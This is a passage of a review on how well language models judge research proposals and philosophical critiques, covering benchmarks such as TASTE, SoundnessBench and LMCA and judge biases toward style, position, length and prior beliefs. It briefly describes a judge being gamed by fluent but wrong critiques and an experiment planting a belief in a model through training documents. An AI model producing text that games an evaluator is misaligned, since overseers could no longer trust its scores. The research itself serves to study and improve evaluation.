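Other results suggest that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

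Each of those 18 pairs contained two answers to the same question. The researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions but often favoured the closer answer anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. By the standard of the changed-facts test, neither the fit to the question nor the order of the proposals should have affected the models' choices.

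Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on TASTE, even though they were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks, which test how well models carry out tasks on their own.

The gap between 60% and 77% also needs careful interpretation. The 77% applies to proposals that at least one researcher found easy to separate, after a discussion that the models did not have. On the full set of proposals, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance. The labels are opinions about research that nobody had carried out, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been good judgement.

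### Approving and rejecting single plans

A judge who has to approve or reject a single plan also needs a pass mark. Ho, Liu and colleagues found in *SoundnessBench* (2026) that the wording of the prompt can greatly change that mark. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. A proposal counted as sound if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis.

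For most proposals, the labels came from conference reviewers' soundness scores. Those reviewers had read the full papers, so Ho and colleagues also recruited 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Twelve models judged the same proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the harsher one told the model to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

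| Model | Unsound proposals rejected, standard then harsh | Sound proposals accepted, standard then harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4%, then 55.6% | 100%, then 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4%, then 83.6% | 100%, then 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, then 100% | 69.8%, then 0% |
| Average of 12 models | 35.2%, then 85.0% | 91.1%, then 32.5% |

The percentages imply that the researchers considered 241 of the 327 proposals unsound. Llama caught 13 of these under the standard prompt and 134 under the harsher one, but the number of sound proposals it wrongly rejected also rose, from none to 22 of 86. GPT-5.4 had looked like the best critic under the standard prompt, but under the harsher one it rejected every proposal, so its verdicts were useless for telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

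A judge needs to reject unsound plans more often than sound ones. Under the standard prompt, the average model rejected 35% of the unsound plans and 9% of the sound ones, a difference of 26 points. Under the harsher prompt, it rejected 85% of the unsound plans and 67.5% of the sound ones, a difference of 17.5 points. The average model became much stricter without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Llama was an exception, and its difference rose from 5 to 30 points, because it had been approving almost everything and the harsher prompt made it use whatever ability it had to distinguish them.

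Which prompt is better also depends on how many of the plans are sound. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 proposals, ten of them sound, and Llama performs as it did in this test. The standard prompt would approve all ten sound proposals along with 85 unsound ones. The harsher prompt would approve seven sound and 40 unsound ones, which is probably better if experiments are expensive. If 90 of the 100 were sound, the harsher prompt would reject 23 sound proposals to avoid approving about five unsound ones.

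Ho and colleagues also ran what amounts to a changed-facts test. They altered 100 proposals with good reviewer scores so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model clearly responded to the content when the flaw was severe, but Ho and colleagues report that it remained insensitive to subtler flaws. Testing with obvious errors can therefore make a judge look much better than it will be on real plans.

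Only one researcher judged each of the 327 proposals, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed, and another expert might also have approved some of the proposals that the models wrongly approved. Still, models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals under the standard prompt whether the labels came from the researchers or from the conference reviewers, so disagreement between experts probably doesn't explain all of these approvals.

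### Comparing plans with later results

Instead of relying on experts' opinions, *IDEATASTE* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' research proposals with what human researchers went on to do. Six models searched the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A model judge then broke the proposals and the papers published in 2026 into parts, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, and looked for matches, with unusual matches counting for more.

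Human researchers rarely match each other closely either. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another, only 11–14% of the ideas matched, depending on the field. The models' proposals reached 18% of that human level on average, and 26% for the literature they cited. The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach.

A proposal with a low match might still contain a good idea that everyone else missed. People writing in 2026 could also react to each other's new work, which the models couldn't see. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The models' proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably not good ideas that others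 had missed.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report almost the opposite pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a model that improves on a human study's method counts as better in Hall and Myers's test but gets no credit in IdeaTaste for an approach that no human paper shares.

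*TasteVal* avoids both problems by running the experiments. In it, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. The model could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task.

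Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the expert. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

The multiplier measures speed more than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. Finding the same solution in half the time is still very useful.

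Models can beat experts at designing experiments but barely beat chance at judging proposals. The models were different, and Opus 5.5 was not tested in TASTE. The tasks also differed. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, clear feedback for TasteVal, so a model can try a bad idea, see a poor score and change course. In TASTE, a model has to predict what experts would think of research that nobody has done. The river town's decision is closer to TASTE in this respect, because the town will have spent the money years before a flood tests the wall.

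## Rating arguments against an expert rubric

The river town can't test its plan before paying for it, but people can still check whether an objection to it is good. If a critic shows that the new site for the 200 houses is also on the flood plain, even those who want to move the houses can see that the plan has a problem.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of position texts, critiques meant to refute them, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The model under test rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how well its ratings match the experts'.

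### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA covers "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible answer and no agreed method for finding one, but which people can make progress on by arguing. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer, which experiments can settle. The position texts deal with ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety, among other subjects.

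Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway tram to save five others, so consequences can't be all that matters. Or he could object that the theory fails when outcomes have infinite value.

Philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is true, but Cooper and colleagues think people on both sides could agree on much about Bob's objections to it. The tram objection is more central to the theory, although it relies on intuition. The infinity objection is harder to dispute but matters less, and it is almost irrelevant if Alice has said she is defending the theory only for finite cases. LMCA pairs every critique with a specific position because an objection's value depends on the text it answers.

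The evidence that people agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions is mostly informal. Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks teach those arguments. In one case, their raters held opposite views about a critique's conclusion but largely agreed on its strength. However, the raters did not score the conclusions, so the study can't show how much easier it is to agree about arguments.

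### The seven dimensions

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks | A score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | it would collapse |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | it refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique claims is true? | everything |
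| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what the critique means? | its meaning is precise |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument? | all of it |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? | it makes only one |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | it refutes the position and is otherwise high-quality |

A critique can be entirely true and still useless. For example, "The flood wall is 41 years old, not 40" would score 1 for correctness and 0 for centrality if nothing in the position depended on the wall's exact age. A critique that makes one sound argument and nine bad ones loses marks for correctness, but it keeps the full strength of the sound argument and can still refute the position.

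Several of the rubric's rules penalise phrases that make a weak critique seem substantial. A complaint that the position "ignores important complexities" adds nothing unless the critique explains what they are. Saying that most experts disagree does not strengthen a critique. Nor does saying that a policy "could have downsides" without naming one, because the policy's supporters already know that it could.

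The clarity score depends on how exact the meaning is, not how easy the text is to read. A dense proof can score 1 if its meaning is exact, while a smooth but ambiguous paragraph scores lower.

Style still affects the overall rating. Raters begin with how far the critique refutes the position, then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Under the rubric, insight and good writing might raise a score from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the surrounding text is unclear, rambling and full of errors. Model scores on LMCA depend mainly on this overall rating, so they partly reflect style. An evaluator who wants to measure only the damage to the position can use centrality times strength instead.

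### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Centrality is the proportion of the position that would fail if the attacked claims were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims, expressed as a proportion. Multiplying the two gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes.

Suppose a position text gives the town's wall a 75% chance of failing in the next big flood, because the north and south sections each have an independent 50% chance of giving way and the wall fails if either does. One critic proves that the north section is sound, which lowers the chance of failure by a third, from 75% to 50%. Another critic argues that both sections are sound but proves it only for the north.

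| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the north section's 50% and refutes it | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Attacks both and refutes only the north section's | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both critics weakened the argument equally, but only the product of strength and centrality reflects this. The critic who also tried to defend the south section would lose marks if only strength counted, and a critic could get full marks for centrality by attacking everything without proving anything.

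Raters often can't tell exactly which claim a critique attacks. For example, one position text praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking tactically. A critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C is sure to lose and B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think tactically.

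One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying each rater's two scores gives almost the same result, 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Such differences are so common that Cooper and colleagues don't try to resolve them, and they never score a model on strength or centrality separately.

### Aunt Dahlia and the is/ought gap

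Many philosophers hold that facts about what *is* the case can't by themselves prove what anyone *ought* to do. One position text in LMCA claims to have found a proof that does this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the text argues that both premises are purely factual.

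One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word appears only as part of what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who believes that nobody has any moral obligations could still accept the premise, just as anyone can accept "Tom believes the Earth is flat" without believing it is. Three experts each gave the critique 1 for centrality, because the position would fail if one of its premises were a moral claim. But they rated its strength at 0, 0 and 0.10, and its overall quality at 0, 0 and 0.05.

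Claude Opus 4 rated the critique 0.9 overall and gave a reason for its score on each dimension of the rubric. It noted that premise 1 describes a belief, which defeats the critique. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim through the content of the belief, and called this a well-known fallacy. The explanation is tidy and the scores fit the reasons, so a reader would have to think about the premise itself to notice the mistake.

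A better critique is that premise 2 contains the "ought". For the conclusion to follow, that premise has to cover Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, so it must imply the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Someone who denies that anyone has moral obligations can accept premise 1, but would then have to reject premise 2. The same three experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1 overall.

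The two critiques begin in almost the same words, and the experts found both clear, so a judge can't rely much on style to tell them apart and has to work out which premise is wrong. Cooper and colleagues report that showing models some rated examples can make them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

The experts agree, but their judgment is still open to dispute. Premise 2 doesn't mention obligations, and it would imply none if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs, so a philosopher could argue that it is factual. That argument would weaken the better critique, but it wouldn't make the critique of premise 1 any stronger.

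### The ranking error

An evaluator could score a model by the average squared gap between its ratings and the experts', but this measure rewards caution. Suppose experts rated every critique either 0 or 1, and a model could tell which in 80% of cases. Its average squared error would be 0.20 if it answered 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answered 0.2 or 0.8, although its judgement would be no better. In the 2025 data, only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a program that gave every critique the average rating, just over 0.3.

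Cooper and colleagues therefore used a measure based on ranking, which they call the weighted pairwise ranking error. It compares every pair of critiques of the same position. If the model puts a pair in the same order as the expert, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the gap between the expert's two scores, and if it ties them, the loss is half that gap. Then

error for a position = sum of the losses / number of pairs

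and the model's final score is the average over all positions, so lower is better. Suppose a position has three critiques with these overall ratings:

| Critique | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The expert scored A 0.5 higher than B, but the model ranks B above A. It orders the other two pairs correctly, so its error is 0.5/3 = 0.167. If it had reversed only B and C, which the expert scored 0.3 apart, the error would have been 0.3/3 = 0.1. Random guessing would reverse each pair half the time, for an average error of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3)/6 = 0.267.

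The weighting is sensible because a small gap between two expert scores may just be noise. But using rankings means a model can rate every critique far too generously without penalty, as long as the order is right. The measure also can't use positions that have only one critique.

### Results in 2025

The 2025 version of LMCA had 951 rated critiques. The ranking test used 856 pairs of critiques across 255 positions. These are some of the results:

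| Judge | Ranking error | Approximate share of the maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

Guessing loses half of each gap on average, which puts the maximum error at about 0.346, and the last column is based on this. GPT-5 did much better than chance but still reversed nearly a quarter of the comparisons, weighted by gap size. The 95% intervals for the top three models were about 0.02 either way, so their order is uncertain.

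Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better. Cooper and colleagues had worried that more training to please users might make more capable models worse judges, but these results suggest that any such effect was smaller than the gains in ability.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode made little difference in 2025. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers trained these modes mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill didn't carry over to philosophy. However, their prompt told every model to think step by step, so the models were doing some reasoning even with the mode off.

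*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which is mainly about a model trained on the LMCA ratings, reports a newer test of whether reasoning helps. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it rated critiques immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller model, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. The test was small, but it suggests that reasoning now helps at least one strong model. Opus 4.8's error is also well below GPT-5's 0.080, but the two tests used different sets of critiques, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

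### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined it with two other tests:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

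The LMCA part of the index uses a correlation instead of the ranking error. According to Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes the results, the score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. In the example with critiques A, B and C, the correlation is 0.65, so the model would score 65. The real calculation pools critiques of different positions, so it can also use positions that have only one critique. Higher scores are now better, and there is no simple way to convert the 2025 errors into the new scores.

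Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because experts' ratings are noisy. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 (95% interval ±2.1). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the best models would begin to approach LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

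A model might match a typical expert some time before that. If each expert's ratings correlate at 0.85 with an ideal judge's, and the experts' errors are independent, two experts' ratings should correlate at about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. A model with an LMCA score of 72 would then agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. This estimate is rough because the test compares models with an average of several ratings for some critiques and a single rating for others.

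The index is also only a loose guide to how well a model judges arguments, since 40 of its 100 points come from the other two tests. A model with perfect scores on those two tests would need only 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the index with Anthropic, whose model ranked first. An independent test would be useful, but Epoch AI's results don't provide one because they come from the index's own leaderboard. The dataset isn't public, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the ratings, though researchers can apply for access. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to check that training models to avoid risk had left their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged.

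### One main rater

Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. The 2026 version has 2,140 ratings, but at least 782 of its critiques, more than half, have only one. A model could therefore gain marks by matching one person's habits and opinions.

To check this, other researchers rated some of the same critiques without seeing her scores. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a second formula, in which Δ is the difference between the two raters' scores, ignoring its sign:

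distance = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

If the human rater scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity scores count, because ratings of a critique's strength mean little if the rater can't tell what it is arguing. For the Aunt Dahlia critique that Claude Opus 4 overrated, the distance between the model and Emery Cooper is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The average distances were much smaller:

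| Other rater | Critiques in common | Other rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three gave ratings closer to hers than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time. This is good evidence that her ratings reflect more than personal taste. But these researchers work together and use the same rubric, so they may share opinions that other philosophers would reject.

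### The validation set

Cooper and colleagues also randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions for closer study. Four researchers rated all of the critiques, and two others rated some. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their ratings, with instructions to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

| Ratings | Average distance from the experts' final average |
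|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison somewhat favours the experts because the average includes each expert's own final ratings. Baig and colleagues avoided this problem in *TASTE*, their test on AI safety proposals. But the experts' separate ratings in the previous table don't have this flaw, and they are also closer to one another than to GPT-5's.

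The LMCA raters agreed much more than the *TASTE* researchers, whose preferences before discussion matched only slightly more often than chance. One likely reason is that the LMCA raters judged whether an argument works, while the *TASTE* researchers judged which untested research was more promising. LMCA also has a more detailed rubric and many plainly bad critiques, which make agreement easier.

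Emery Cooper's first ratings were a distance of 0.123 from the final average. After she double-checked most of them, but before any discussion, the distance fell to 0.077, so rechecking removed much of the noise. She could also see the model judges' ratings, but she thought they contributed little and that most of the improvement came from rechecking.

In the wider dataset, she rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This probably corrected real mistakes, but it could also make models look better than they are. Correcting her mistakes where a model disagreed with her raises the model's score, but mistakes she shares with the model cause no disagreement, so they go unchecked and still count as correct for the model.

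### What experts still disagree about

Most large disagreements in the validation set shrank to 0.3 or less after discussion. These disagreements most often arose because raters interpreted a text differently or had different views about how much detail a critique needs. Under the rubric, raters should read texts fairly literally to limit differences in interpretation. If a position has two equally plausible meanings and a critique refutes only one, the critique should get a very low score.

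Three disagreements remained large. One concerned a critique of a text arguing that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, both have lived with the same constraint, so it is odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique 0.70 or more overall, but Emery Cooper, the only rater for most critiques in the dataset, gave it 0.35. The raters differed over how convincing they found the comparison, and discussion couldn't settle that.

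Raters can also disagree when a critique relies on a disputed theory. One position text argues that choosing a deaf embryo during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique is that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and a child from another embryo would have been a different person. Philosophers have raised serious objections to this principle, though many people find it convincing at first. A rater who takes those objections into account will give the critique a lower score than one who doesn't, and the rubric doesn't specify how much outside knowledge to use.

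In both cases, rating the argument comes close to deciding the philosophical question itself. Cooper and colleagues accept that rating arguments makes the results less subjective but not objective. They found that differences of interpretation caused more disagreement than differences of opinion, but say other raters might have produced a different result.

### Recognisable authors

Except in some early ratings, raters couldn't see who or what had written a critique. But the writing often made it obvious when a model had written it, so hiding the source only partly prevents bias. An expert who expects model-written critiques to be bad might read them less generously.

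A model could also do well as a judge by favouring long critiques in the researchers' style, without following the arguments. About half of the critiques in the 2025 version were written by models, and these were weak more often than the rest. The long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong. Comparing only critiques of the same position doesn't remove this shortcut, because one position can have both a strong human critique and a weak model-written one.

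At least one model seems to have overrated poor critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any training on LMCA, Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 model-written ones and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Fluent or confident prose may have raised its ratings.

The way researchers chose the critiques could also explain the difference. They had models write many critiques and had model judges rate them. They then picked from those that the best judges disagreed on or rated highly. The dataset therefore contains more bad critiques that model judges rate highly than an ordinary sample would. This makes the test harder, but it also means 29% probably overestimates how often model-written critiques in general would fool Qwen.

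### Scoring critiques that models write

The same data can help test how well a model argues. The model under test writes a new critique of a position text that already has three expert-rated critiques. A second model reads the rubric and the three rated critiques, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. The index doesn't yet include this test, but they hope to add a measure of how well models argue.

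The rated examples show the model judge what a 0.2 or a 0.9 looks like for that position. In the Aunt Dahlia case, they would also show that blaming premise 1 gets almost no credit and blaming premise 2 gets nearly full marks. That makes it easy to rate a fourth critique that repeats one of these points, but the examples help less if the critique raises an objection no expert has considered. The judge then has to work out whether the objection succeeds, which Claude Opus 4 failed to do with premise 1.

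Training the critique-writing model on these ratings would be riskier than using them to test it, because Qwen's results suggest that a judge can overrate bad critiques that are well written. Experts would need to keep rating samples of the new critiques to check whether they were improving or only becoming more appealing to the judge.

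## What sways judges besides the reasoning

A judge may overrate a bad critique because it is well written, or because they can't see what is wrong with it. To separate these causes, a researcher can change one feature of a text, keep its reasoning the same and see whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had a language model make such edits, for example by padding an answer or adding an invented book citation. They then calculated

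robustness rate = verdicts unchanged by the edit / all verdicts

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has been edited, so Ye and colleagues had them judge the original pairs twice. If 95% of verdicts stay the same on a repeat and 80% stay the same after an invented citation is added, the citation probably changed about 15% of them.

### Grammar, tone and layout

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 everyday questions. Some answers contained factual errors; one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Others were accurate but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

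The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two models. They chose between two answers at a time, and Wu and Aji used the choices to calculate Elo ratings. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
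| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Both models rated fluent answers with major errors above true answers with bad grammar, and long answers with minor errors above short correct ones. The crowd workers did too, but they barely distinguished between any of the answers. Their ratings imply that they would choose a correct answer over one with major errors only 59% of the time. The experts rated true but ungrammatical answers far above fluent ones with major errors, though they judged only 200 pairs.

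Some of these preferences are defensible. The minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and the models had instructions to consider detail as well as accuracy. A full answer with a few wrong numbers may be more useful than a brief correct one.

Wu and Aji (2025) tried to fix this by collecting separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated short correct answers (1158) well above long ones with several minor errors (993), the reverse of its overall verdict. Crowd workers' judgments did not improve significantly. On accuracy, they still rated short answers with major errors (955) about as highly as short correct ones (963).

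Even GPT-4 didn't keep the ratings entirely separate. When rating accuracy, it scored answers with one minor error (1120) above ungrammatical answers with no factual errors (1018).

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues measured how heavily a model judge penalises different faults. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with an older GPT-4's. They altered one model's answers in four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

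| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison is uneven, because sarcasm affects every sentence while the false fact may affect only one. Compression may also have removed useful detail. But a single false premise can ruin an argument, so a judge who deducts only 13% for a false claim is a poor judge of reasoning.

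Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to score each answer on five criteria and overall. Across the models they tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge's general impression of an answer may have shaped all of its scores.

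Their other main finding is that model judges' preferences are a poor guide to more concrete measures of a model. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have answer keys. Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so a training comparison is more informative. When one model received further training on preferences, its score from the judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on knowledge tests fell from 23.6 to 21.8. It improved by 1.9 points at following instructions and by 5.0 on safety. The higher judge score may reflect a real improvement in the model's explanations, but it does not reflect greater knowledge.

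Later judges still respond strongly to layout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple format for headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of five model judges strongly preferred markdown, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which rich formatting and fake references swayed human judges as well as models.

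### Position and length

Judges also favour answers because of the order in which they appear. Researchers isolate this bias by showing the same two texts again in reverse order, but they report it in two ways that can give very different impressions.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of texts, each in both orders. For 20 pairs it picks whichever text comes first both times, for another 20 it picks whichever comes second both times, and for the other 60 it picks the same text in both orders. The first position wins exactly half of the 200 verdicts, so the judge has no overall preference for a position, even though the order decided the result for 40 of the 100 pairs.

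*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured overall position preference as the distance between the first position's win rate and 50%. That distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted how often judges reversed their verdicts when the order was swapped. When judges had to name a winner, GPT-OSS-120b reversed 24% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 53%, which is about the rate expected from a coin toss. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 reversed 55.6% of its verdicts on one set of long texts. A low overall preference is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter, even for a strong model.

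The order of the arguments can also determine whether a debate helps the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one group of judges based on the open model Gemma was right 77% of the time before the debates. Afterwards, they were right 94.8% of the time if the correct argument came first and 29.3% if it came second.

Human judges also have position biases, but not always the same ones as language models. Wu and Aji's experts tended to favour the second answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-1 favoured the first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers tried to bias human judges towards one side. The judges chose that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, so testing only one order would have greatly changed how well this appeared to work.

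**Length.** All of Wu and Aji's judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4 most and the experts least. But longer answers usually contain more information, so a better test is to add text with no useful content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed piece of harmless padding and measured a bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that cheap models strongly preferred longer, more elaborate texts, while frontier models showed no such preference. A correction for length that suits one judge could therefore introduce an error with another.

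### Agreement with the conclusion

If a judge already favours one conclusion, reversing the order or removing the bullet points won't help. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias with 27,756 arguments on subjective questions, misinformation and harmful claims. They controlled the stance of the arguments so they could compare similar arguments for opposite positions. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

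One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, while human raters gave both a 1. The model praised the second sentence for relying on evidence, though neither sentence contains any.

Zahraei and colleagues found that all 15 models favored assertions that matched their trained beliefs. The average gap in scores between these bare assertions and equally bare assertions of the opposite was as high as 3.4 points. In the most extreme cases, an assertion that matched the model's beliefs scored 6 or 7 while a well-made argument against it scored 1 or 2. The researchers tried four prompts, including one with an instruction to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement. None removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions of this kind made it worse in 35–43% of conditions.

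One objection is that true claims are more persuasive to an informed reader. Someone judging reasoning should also penalise false premises. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect, raising its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7.

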